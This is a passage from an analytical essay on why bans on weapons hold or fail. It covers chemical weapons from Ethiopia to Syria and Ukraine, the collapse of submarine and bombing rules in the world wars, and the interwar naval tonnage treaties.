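A gas attack can help its user without injuring anyone, because the masks and suits that protect enemy soldiers also hamper them. In US Army exercises in the 1980s, units in full protective gear took longer to complete their attacks, had more trouble communicating and more often fired on their own side. The advantage is smaller for an army that has to advance over the ground it has gassed, because its own soldiers must wear the gear too.

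Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, provides the best battlefield evidence. According to Devereaux, Iraq turned to gas when its attempt at a war of movement failed, first to stop massed Iranian infantry and later to prepare its own attacks. In April 1988 it used gas to help retake the Faw peninsula in about two days, after failing to retake it in 1986. Iraqi commanders used gas for years and in growing amounts, so they evidently thought it worth the trouble. How much gas contributed is less clear, because by 1988 Iraq had also rebuilt its army and had far more artillery and tanks than Iran, whose units sometimes lacked even rifles.

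Devereaux describes the Syrian government's army as short of men and modern bombs. It fought by besieging towns and dropping barrels filled with explosives and scrap metal, so gas was worth using if it worked better than those barrels, even if it worked less well than a guided missile. Most of the gas victims were civilians, who had no protection. In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in the besieged town of Douma, and within about a day the rebels holding the town agreed to leave. The attack may have hastened the surrender, but the town had been under siege for years and was already close to falling.

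Terror of this kind counts as military utility because it helps the user win. Iraq and Syria therefore disprove the general claim that gas is useless, but they are consistent with Devereaux's narrower claim that it is useless to strong armies. They also fit the prediction that a ban fails where the banned weapon adds most to what its user already has.

### Who used gas, and against whom

Armies have used gas repeatedly since 1918, but seldom against an enemy who could retaliate with it. In an interview for *The Living Legacy of WWI* (Carnegie Council, 2018), the writer Zach Dorfman observes that gas disappeared from wars between great powers and that weaker victims became more likely targets.

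| War | Who used gas on the battlefield | Could the other side retaliate? | Did the other side have protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No | Almost none |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | Japan | Not in kind | Little |
| Main European powers, 1939–45 | None | Yes, in kind | Yes |
| North Yemen's civil war, 1962–70 | Egypt | No | Almost none |
| Iraq and Iran, 1980–88 | Iraq | Not on a similar scale | Little at first, more later |
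| Gulf War, 1991 | None | Yes, with nuclear or superior conventional weapons | Yes |
| Syrian civil war, 2011–24 | Mainly the government | No | Almost none |

The most informative comparisons are between different enemies of the same state. Japan used gas often in China but hardly at all against American forces. Egypt used it in Yemen but not against Israel in 1967 or 1973. Iraq gassed Iranian troops until 1988 but did not use its chemical weapons in 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of its army. Iraq had largely the same government and generals in both wars, so an aversion to using gas against anyone cannot explain the difference. Stigma could explain it only if it protected some enemies and not others. This is possible, since the ban on expanding bullets had not covered colonial wars.

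Retaliation and protection are harder to separate, because a country with the industry to make gas can usually also make masks. The Iran–Iraq war is a partial test. Many Iranian soldiers had masks by 1988, yet Iraq relied heavily on gas in its offensives that year, when Iran still could not retaliate on the same scale. This suggests that the weak threat of retaliation mattered more than any shortage of masks, although Iranian training and equipment remained uneven.

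Ethiopia is a difficult case for Devereaux's account. Italy had aircraft, tanks and artillery that the Ethiopians lacked, and it would probably have won without gas. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. When Ethiopia protested, Italy cited Ethiopian atrocities, including the alleged use of expanding bullets, as grounds for reprisals. The League of Nations imposed limited sanctions on Italy for the invasion but no separate penalty for the gas. A state with superior conventional weapons broke the ban for a modest gain, apparently because it expected almost no consequences.

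Yet strong armies have fought many opponents who could not retaliate and have seldom used lethal gas on them. Devereaux argues that they did not need it. He points out that American, British and Iraqi government forces cleared the Iraqi city of Fallujah in under two months in 2004, while the sieges of the Syrian war lasted for years. His explanation works less well for Vietnam, where American conventional weapons did not bring victory and the enemy sheltered in tunnels. American troops used tear gas there, which Washington did not regard as banned, but they did not use lethal gas. Stigma or fear of setting a precedent fits the decision not to use lethal gas better than a lack of need for it.

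### Why states destroyed their stocks

Both superpowers kept large stocks of gas during the Cold War. In Devereaux's account, American planners came to see gas mainly as a step between conventional and nuclear war, and President Nixon renounced its first use in 1969. The Soviet Union was more interested and planned to use gas where it had run out of small nuclear weapons, but its planners also came to see it as less important. But the United States began making new chemical shells in 1987, after a break of nearly two decades, because the Reagan administration wanted to deter a Soviet gas attack.

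That decision suggests why the two governments could later disarm together. A gas stockpile held mainly to deter gas attacks could be worth keeping while a rival had one too, but it would lose most of its value once the rival destroyed its own, provided that each side could check on the other. Nuclear weapons are different because they also deter conventional attack.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provided the means to check compliance. Members must declare their weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects chemical factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed by July 2023. Joanna Roper welcomed the result on Britain's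 behalf that autumn in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*.

Devereaux considers this destruction the best evidence for his view. The United States and Russia refuse to join the treaties against mines and cluster munitions, yet both gave up their declared gas stocks and with them the ability to use gas on a large scale at short notice. He infers that they expected no future use for it. The inference is reasonable, and it rests on costly government actions rather than statements. Trabucco instead credits the chemical weapons treaty's inspections and near-universal condemnation with turning a partial ban into a strong one. The two explanations are compatible, since low utility may have made the great powers willing to disarm while inspections made it safe for them to do so.

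China is still dealing with chemical weapons that the Japanese army left behind after the war of 1937–45. At a meeting of the convention's members in November 2026, China's delegation complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying them, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

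### Syria after the fall of Assad

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and an American threat to bomb the country. It declared a stockpile, which other states helped to destroy, but its forces kept using gas. In 2018 the convention's members gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria.

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes the latest such finding. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The cylinder hit a cave system, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. Caves protect people well against ordinary bombs, so gas may have an advantage against such a target, though the finding does not establish why the crew attacked it.

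The OPCW had raised 26 questions about Syria's declarations since 2014, and by March 2026 only seven had been resolved. More than 100 sites might have been connected with the weapons programme. The new government, which took power after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, gave inspectors tens of thousands of pages of documents, but there were still mishaps. When inspectors reached a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

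Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors in Syria found undeclared chemical munitions in May 2026, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. Britain called the find further proof that Assad had deceived other governments, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Two months later the OPCW restored the voting rights Syria had lost in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

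The convention thus failed to stop a determined violator from hiding weapons for more than a decade. Inspectors noticed early on that Syria's account was incomplete, but they could not settle the matter until the government changed.

### Ukraine, Sudan and the limits of enforcement

The war in Ukraine tests the ban in a long conflict between two large, well-equipped armies. On three visits, OPCW experts confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas banned in war. They did not say who had used it, and each side has accused the other.

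Ukraine then investigated a 2024 attack itself, with OPCW assistance, and concluded that Russian troops had used tear gas (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated social media post. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 such attacks, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов*, 2026).

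If that count is even roughly right, these are not isolated violations. In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chemicals to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions, where ordinary shells may not reach them. In this kind of trench warfare, adding tear gas seems more useful than relying on conventional weapons alone, even when both armies have masks. Devereaux leaves non-lethal agents out of his argument, so the attacks do not directly contradict him. But they weaken the simple rule of "no gas", because soldiers under attack cannot immediately tell a non-lethal gas from a lethal one. Still, the attacks have not led to large-scale use of lethal gas in nearly five years of war.

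Sudan resembles the older pattern, if the allegations are true. The army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. Witnesses say that in September 2024 an aircraft dropped barrel-like objects near an oil refinery held by the group, and that about 20 workers then had trouble breathing. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarises a study by former OPCW officials, who interviewed eight witnesses. They found the accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible but could not identify the substance or establish that it was a weapon. The Washington Post described documents, supplied by Middle Eastern security officials, that pointed to a stock of 290 chemical munitions. Experts who thought the documents credible said that only access to the sites could settle the question. Sudan's government denies using chemical weapons.

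In October 2026, Yemen's government accused the Houthi movement of using toxic substances in the city of Taiz, where government forces reported that civilians had suffocated or lost consciousness. The claim was still under investigation, according to The National's *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (2026).

Chemicals have also been used for assassination. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died with a lethal toxin in his body. The OPCW's director-general replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under the convention. Killing one person secretly requires none of the stocks, training or delivery systems that battlefield use does, so such cases are weak evidence of whether armies want chemical weapons again.

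The OPCW can do little about most of these allegations on its own. Its power to name perpetrators covers only Syria, and extending it to another country would take a decision by the member states. On Sudan, the OPCW's director-general told members in March 2026 that he had no authority to act on his own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. Money is another constraint. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

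## Submarines and aerial bombing: why the rules broke in war

In the Second World War, the main powers kept the ban on gas by leaving their gas in storage. They could not do the same with submarines and bombers, which they used every day, so crews had to decide which targets the rules allowed, often at night or through a periscope. Restraint in submarine warfare began to weaken within weeks, and restraint in bombing cities ended within a year. The rules broke either because the weapons were too valuable to restrain or because nobody could follow the rules in practice.

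### The proposal to ban submarines

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at The Hague in 1899. The British Admiralty thought most of the Russian agenda absurd but liked this idea. Its head of naval intelligence, Reginald Custance, called the submarine "the arm of the weaker navy" in a memorandum that Anderson quotes in *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*. Custance expected a ban to make British blockades more effective. The British naval delegate, John Fisher, supported a ban if every state accepted it, and most delegates agreed, including Germany's and Russia's. The United States and France led the opposition, and the proposal failed because support was not unanimous.

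Hardly anyone foresaw how important submarines would become. Scharre and Lamberth report that many people expected their short range to limit them to defending coasts. Navies planned to use them mainly against warships, according to Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*. Chester Nimitz, then a young American officer, recommended this in 1912 and later commanded the fleet whose submarines destroyed much of Japan's merchant shipping. Britain had wanted to ban submarines, but by 1914 it had 73, the largest force in the world, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025).

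The failed proposal only partly supports the utility thesis. States already disagreed according to what each expected to gain, but they rejected the ban when most of them considered submarines a minor weapon.

### Why submarines struggled to follow the law

A warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but under prize law it had to stop a merchant ship and search it for war supplies. It could sink the merchant ship only in some circumstances, and only after making sure that the crew was safe. A large surface warship could put some of its own sailors aboard a captured ship or take the crew prisoner. A submarine had no sailors to spare and no room for prisoners.

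A submarine also had to surface to give a warning, and on the surface it was easy to attack. Mallison gives the typical speed of a German submarine in the First World War as 10 to 14 knots on the surface and about five underwater, while a destroyer could reach 28 to 30. A merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine by ramming it, and even a small gun could damage its hull badly enough to stop it from diving.

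Britain made it more dangerous for submarines to follow the rules. It began arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the guns were only for defence against other armed merchant ships. Britain's ambassador assured the United States that these ships would never fire first. But their captains had instructions to fire on any submarine that was obviously chasing them. Britain also used Q-ships, warships disguised as harmless merchant vessels, to lure submarines to the surface and sink them.

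In January 1916 the American government told the warring states that guns on merchant ships now seemed to be offensive weapons, because they were meant to overpower submarines and prevent a search. It asked one side to stop arming merchant ships and the other to stop attacking without warning. Neither side agreed to a lasting arrangement.

### Germany's changes of policy, 1914 to 1917

At first, German submarines mainly attacked warships and usually followed prize law when they stopped merchant ships. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area as part of its blockade. Germany responded in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, in which its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. In May a submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans.

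After American protests over this and a later sinking, Germany ordered its captains in August 1915 not to sink passenger ships without warning. It alternated between attack and restraint through 1916. Britain could do little to retaliate in kind, since its blockade had already stopped most German trade by sea. Germany therefore held back largely because it feared that the neutral United States would enter the war.

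In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, argued that the risk of war with the United States was worth taking. He calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. On 1 February 1917 Germany began sinking almost any ship in the waters around Britain without warning.

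| Period | Shipping sunk by German submarines, approximate tons per month | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 1916 to January 1917 | 325,000 | Warning usually required |
| February 1917 | 520,000 | No warning required |
| April 1917 | 860,000 | No warning required |
| February to June 1917, average | 650,000 | No warning required |

The earlier figure shows that submarines could do a great deal of damage while largely following the rules. Sinkings roughly doubled after Germany abandoned the rules, although part of the increase came from having more submarines at sea. Germany would have given up this extra damage by continuing to comply.

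Holtzendorff was right about the tonnage, but Britain did not make peace, and the United States declared war in April. In May, Britain began grouping merchant ships into convoys with naval escorts, and losses gradually fell. The submarines were still very effective. According to figures that Mallison takes from the British admiral John Jellicoe, Britain was using about 2,900 ships, boats and aircraft against 178 German submarines by November 1917.

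### Rules that navies accepted on paper

Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22. France, Italy and Japan opposed this. The American delegation's own advisory committee also opposed it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*. But Watts reports that the delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams from the American public in favour of restraining submarines and 4,000 in favour of using them freely.

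The conference instead produced a treaty that applied prize law to submarines. A submarine that could not follow the rules had to let the merchant ship go, and anyone who broke them could face trial as if for piracy. The treaty never took effect because all five signatories had to ratify it and France never did.

Britain again proposed banning submarines at the London naval conference of 1930, this time with American support, but Japan and other states objected. Article 22 of the resulting treaty repeated that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before placing its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. The treaty omitted the earlier clause on criminal punishment, as a defence lawyer pointed out at Nuremberg (trial transcript, Harvard Law School, 1946). A 1936 agreement restated the rules, and Germany joined it.

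W. Hays Parks, whose work Watts discusses, thinks the treaties were an attempt to make submarines useless through humanitarian rules after attempts to abolish them failed. Britain had the most to gain because it had a large surface fleet and depended on seaborne trade. Other navies could sign without giving up any submarines, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they meant to comply in war.

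### From Hitler's order to the Nuremberg judgment

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow prize law. That evening one torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently because its captain mistook the ship for an armed one. Britain again armed merchant ships, and even unarmed ships could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. Within weeks Germany permitted attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped, ships sailing without lights near Britain, and merchant ships clearly identified as hostile. By August 1940, German submarines were allowed to sink almost any ship around Britain on sight.

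The United States abandoned the rules on its first day in the war. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the submarine officer Joel Holwitt. StrategyPage's *Book Review*, which covers the same book, finds Holwitt convincing in his argument that Pearl Harbor was not the only cause of the decision.

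The American case is strong evidence for the utility thesis. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it adopted the same method when its enemy was Japan, an island country that depended on imports. Japan's navy saw American warships as its most important targets, so the United States was not copying a Japanese campaign against merchant ships. Mallison reports that Japan had lost about 9 million tons of merchant shipping by the end of the war, roughly 60 percent of it to American submarines.

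The Nuremberg tribunal judged Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, under rules that his enemies had also broken. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, his lawyer wanted to use written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz to prove that the US Navy had interpreted the rules in the same way. Starrett's *Whatever Sinks Your Boat* notes that Nimitz confirmed the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war.

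The judges did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They found that he had broken the rules by having neutral ships sunk without warning and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. The rules therefore remained law, but the judges added nothing to his ten-year sentence for these violations because the victors had shared the practice.

### Could submarines have complied?

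Navies could have avoided the difficulty of complying with prize law by using submarines only against warships, since submarines would then not have had to stop and search anyone. Scharre and Lamberth mention this as one restraint states could have agreed on. This rule would also have protected the merchant ships that turned out to be the submarine's most valuable targets.

The rules were therefore impracticable mainly for a navy that wanted to attack trade as effectively as possible. Germany's record in late 1916 suggests that it could have kept attacking merchant ships under prize law, though it would have sunk less shipping and put its crews in greater danger. Arming merchant ships increased that danger, but Holtzendorff based his case for ending restraint on how quickly unrestricted attacks could defeat Britain. The perceived military value of unrestricted attacks explains the collapse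 of the submarine rules better than impracticability does.

### Early limits on bombing

The delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed more readily about bombing, because nobody yet had a useful bomber. They prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or "by other similar new methods", according to the conference's final act, reprinted by the ICRC. This wording could also cover aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. The delegates limited the ban to five years because they believed someone would soon invent a steerable, more accurate balloon.

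When the declaration came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy, which were making progress in aviation, opposed an extension. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban but now supported a new one because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Both positions followed from what governments expected aircraft to do. The renewed declaration never won general acceptance, so it did not bind the main air powers in 1914.

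The 1907 conference also extended an existing rule for land warfare to prohibit bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". This rule was badly suited to aircraft. An army that could walk into an undefended town had no need to shell it, but bombers could attack towns far behind the front, which no army was close enough to occupy. A few anti-aircraft guns might also make a city "defended" without protecting its people much.

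All sides bombed cities in the First World War. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people and did little damage, but frightened Londoners and left a lasting impression on the government.

### What governments expected from bombers

Between the wars, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that air attacks on cities would destroy social order and make the population demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. Scharre and Lamberth find no apparent evidence for this figure. In 1937 British planners estimated that a German air offensive might kill 600,000 people in 60 days.

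These fears made governments want limits on bombing, but also made them reluctant to give up their own bombers. The draft rules of 1923 would have prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. They would also have prohibited attacking a military target if aircraft could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, however, aircraft could have bombed a town if the concentration of troops there seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules, and bomber crews of the time would have found them hard to apply.

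In 1932 the American president, Herbert Hoover, made a simpler proposal to abolish all bombers as part of a general disarmament plan. The conference at Geneva did not accept it, partly because some governments feared that a country could turn its airliners into bombers. The next year Britain proposed a ban on bombing but wanted an exception for "police purposes" in remote regions, where it used aircraft to suppress rebellions. Governments could have adopted a clear prohibition before the war, but they could not agree on how to enforce it or which uses to give up.

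### From restraint to the Blitz

In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians. When war began in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany bombs Warsaw and other Polish cities but does not attack British or French cities |
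| 14 May 1940 | German bombers destroy the centre of Rotterdam |
| 15 May 1940 | Britain authorises attacks on industrial targets across Germany |
| 1 August 1940 | Hitler orders attacks on the British air force and aircraft industry, and reserves the decision on "terror attacks" for himself |
| 24 August 1940 | German bombers hit central London by mistake |
| 25 August 1940 | Britain begins bombing Berlin |
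| 7 September 1940 | Germany begins the Blitz, its months-long bombing of London and other British cities |

Germany's different treatment of Poland and Britain supports the view that fear of retaliation mattered. German officials justified bombing Warsaw by saying the city was defended, but London was defended too. Scharre and Lamberth think Poland's inability to strike back was probably more important. Poland managed only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

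False reports and inaccurate bombing made restraint harder to maintain. The attack on Rotterdam killed about 1,000 people, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then widened its bombing to oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. Its crews were still supposed to hit only military targets, but their bombs fell all over the surrounding cities. German leaders could easily mistake this for deliberate attacks on civilians.

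Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and emotion caused the escalation, and that neither government suddenly decided it would benefit from bombing the other's cities. A gas attack was almost certain to be deliberate, but a bomber might miss a railway station by several miles even when everyone involved was trying to follow the rules.

But Britain had great hopes for bombing before the mistake over London. France had surrendered in June 1940, and Britain no longer had an army on the continent that could attack Germany. On 8 July Churchill, now prime minister, wrote to his minister of aircraft production that only a devastating attack on Germany by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down. In terms of the utility thesis, the marginal utility of bombers had risen because Britain had lost its main substitute for them.

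Germany also had a military reason to attack London, since its commanders hoped to force British fighters into a decisive battle over the city. The bombing of Berlin gave Hitler a motive for revenge and a public justification, but it is unclear how long he would have spared London without it.

Accident explains when restraint in bombing collapsed better than it explains why the collapse lasted. A government can apologise for a mistaken attack, and its enemy can choose not to retaliate. But in February 1942 Britain made attacks on civilian morale an official aim, by which time nobody could still blame the bombing on a navigation error. That aim also suited the Royal Air Force's culture, which Legro considers central to the failure of restraint.

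### Was accurate bombing possible?

British bombers could not reliably follow a rule that limited them to military targets. When they flew by day, German fighters shot many of them down; one raid in December 1939 lost 12 of its 22 bombers. At night they were safer but often could not find their targets. A British study in August 1941 compared crews' reports with photographs from their aircraft and found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

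Britain could still have obeyed the rule by bombing only targets far from civilians, but it would have had to give up most attacks on German industry, because factories, ports and railway stations were mostly in cities. As with submarines, the armed forces could comply only by giving up the use they valued most. Unlike a submarine captain, who could usually choose whether to warn a ship before torpedoing it, a bomber crew might hit civilians despite obeying its orders.

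This practical problem made restraint in bombing more fragile than the utility thesis alone would suggest. Air forces went on to attack residential areas deliberately, but for other reasons. They expected the attacks to damage morale and production, and their inaccurate bombers could at least hit something as large as a city.

### Expected and demonstrated value

Before the world wars, governments underestimated submarines and overestimated the effect of bombing on civilians. In 1899, few people expected submarines to threaten a country's food supply. Before the Second World War, planners feared that bombing would kill about 600,000 British civilians in 60 days. German air and missile attacks killed about 60,000 in the whole war.

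The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study, found that bombing had lowered Germans' confidence in victory and in their leaders. Most nevertheless continued to work, partly because the Nazi police state gave them little choice. The heaviest bombing did not lower morale in proportion to the extra bombs. The survey rated attacks on oil plants and transport much more highly, and it judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe. Bombing was therefore a valuable weapon, but not mainly for its effect on morale, which Douhet and Trenchard had emphasized.

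Japan comes closest to supporting the theory that bombing cities can force a country to surrender. It surrendered in August 1945 after American bombers had burned most of its large cities and dropped two atomic bombs. But Japan had also lost most of its merchant shipping, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, so historians still disagree about which of these mattered most.

If only demonstrated value mattered, the rules on bombing civilians should have been easier to keep than the rules on submarines. Both sets of rules failed because governments had to act on what they expected the weapons to achieve, and those expectations changed slowly. Many British leaders still believed that bombing would break German morale, even after seeing Londoners endure months of it.

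The military value that governments saw in submarines and bombers also weakens the argument that vague rules were the main cause. Governments had rejected clear bans on submarines and failed to agree on a ban on bombers, and they accepted complicated rules partly because they wanted to keep the weapons. The 1923 rules were vague, and states had no line on bombing as simple as "no gas". Once the war began, the complicated rules made accidents and false accusations more likely, and each side could then present its own escalation as retaliation.

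### What the law later recovered

The 1923 draft rules on bombing failed, but they still influenced later law. The League of Nations used their principles when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings.

In 1977, states adopted a detailed protocol to the Geneva Conventions that prohibits attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also forbids treating several separate military targets in a city as a single target, which rules out the kind of area bombing used in the Second World War. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its basic rules.

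By then, the new rules required the best-equipped states to give up a method of bombing that had lost much of its value to them. American aircraft had used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam to destroy bridges that had survived hundreds of earlier attacks, so an air force with such weapons no longer had to flatten a district to hit one target in it. The rules have not stopped attacks on cities, particularly by forces that lack accurate weapons or want to terrorise civilians.

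The law on submarines has changed much less. The Lieber Institute finds no new treaty on submarine warfare since the 1930s and counts only three submarine attacks on warships between 1945 and early 2025. No country has repeated the large campaigns against merchant shipping, so the 1936 rules remain in force but have not been tested on that scale again.

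## Naval tonnage and missile treaties: limits on highly valued weapons

Between the world wars, the main naval powers accepted strict limits on battleships, although governments refused to give up submarines and bombers. Most admirals believed that battleships decided who controlled the sea, and governments spent accordingly. Japan's naval budget rose from 83 million yen in 1914 to 484 million in 1921, about a third of state spending that year, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The limits lasted 14 years, so a weapon's high value does not by itself prevent states from limiting it.

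### The Washington treaty of 1922

The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were building battleships against one another. When the Washington conference opened that November, Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they build no more for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix their fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) says his proposal anchored the rest of the negotiations. The ratio was close to the existing balance, since Japan had about 55 percent as many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the United States.

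The final treaty, which appears in full in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 10 |
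| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | 10 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five powers could not start building replacements until November 1931. They also had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and unfinished capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*. That was nearly as much as the 1.8 million tons they kept. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to remove the guns and ammunition from the surplus ships, along with either the side armour or the engines. It then had another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

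The treaty had no inspectors. Members told one another when they started and finished each replacement ship and how large it was. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, so a government could hardly hide an entire battleship.

### Why the powers signed

Japan had the most difficult choice. Its navy wanted 70 percent of American strength because its planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's at a 70 percent ratio but 67 percent stronger at 60 percent, enough for an attack by that standard.

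The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent anyway. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he reasoned a treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. The alternative was a race against a much richer country. Japan's economy was only 18 percent the size of America's, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article. If both countries had spent the same share of their income on battleships, at the same cost per ton, Japan would have built 18 tons for every 100 American tons, rather than the 60 the treaty allowed.

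Kato Tomosaburo's chief naval aide, Kato Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He thought war was inevitable and that once it began the United States could build warships almost without limit, so Japan needed the strongest possible fleet beforehand. The government sided with Kato Tomosaburo. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister during the conference, wanted to move money from the armed forces to infrastructure and education, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

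The three largest powers also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which partly made up for Japan's lower ratio. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, so a US fleet fighting near Japan would have no large base closer than Hawaii.

The United States could afford to win a naval race, but Congress did not want to pay for one. President Warren Harding favoured a strong navy, but Senator William Borah led a campaign against further building. The treaty gave the United States equality with Britain and a clear lead over Japan without the expense of a race. Britain gave up its traditional naval superiority because it had heavy war debts and could not be sure of staying ahead. Its foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared a naval race if the conference failed, according to *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*. Italy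 gained equality with France, which reluctantly accepted its battleship quota and refused to limit its submarines.

The governments at Washington bargained hard over small differences in battleship strength, which would make little sense if they had thought the ships were nearly obsolete. This is evidence against the argument that the treaty worked because battleships were already losing their value, though that argument has some support. American aircraft had sunk a captured German battleship in a test in July 1921, and the treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each old ship for protection against air and submarine attack.

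### Competition in cruisers and hidden weight

The powers could not agree on a total tonnage for smaller warships. The treaty limited each of these to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. Navies soon treated the maximum as a standard design and began a new race in heavy cruisers. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to stop it at Geneva in 1927 but failed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

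The five powers reached a deal in the 1930 London treaty, which also restated the rules on submarine attacks. They agreed to start no replacement battleships before the end of 1936, and Britain, the United States and Japan removed nine more battleships from service. These three also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which France and Italy refused. Japan was allowed 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and about 70 percent in smaller ships overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

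Kato Kanji, by then chief of Japan's naval general staff, tried to get the emperor to block the treaty. The navy's supporters claimed that the civilian government had violated the emperor's right to command the armed forces. Japan ratified the treaty, but in November 1930 an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through.

Some navies also built ships heavier than they admitted. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they displaced about 11,000. It also designed them so that their 6-inch guns could later be replaced with 8-inch ones. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Foreign observers could count ships and estimate their length, but they could not weigh them. The extra weight made individual ships better protected or better armed but did not change the balance between fleets much.

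### Why Japan left

In 1934 talks, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main naval powers, but Britain and the United States refused. That December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Japan also walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the conference, American and British leaders did not seem alarmed, because they were confident of winning another naval race.

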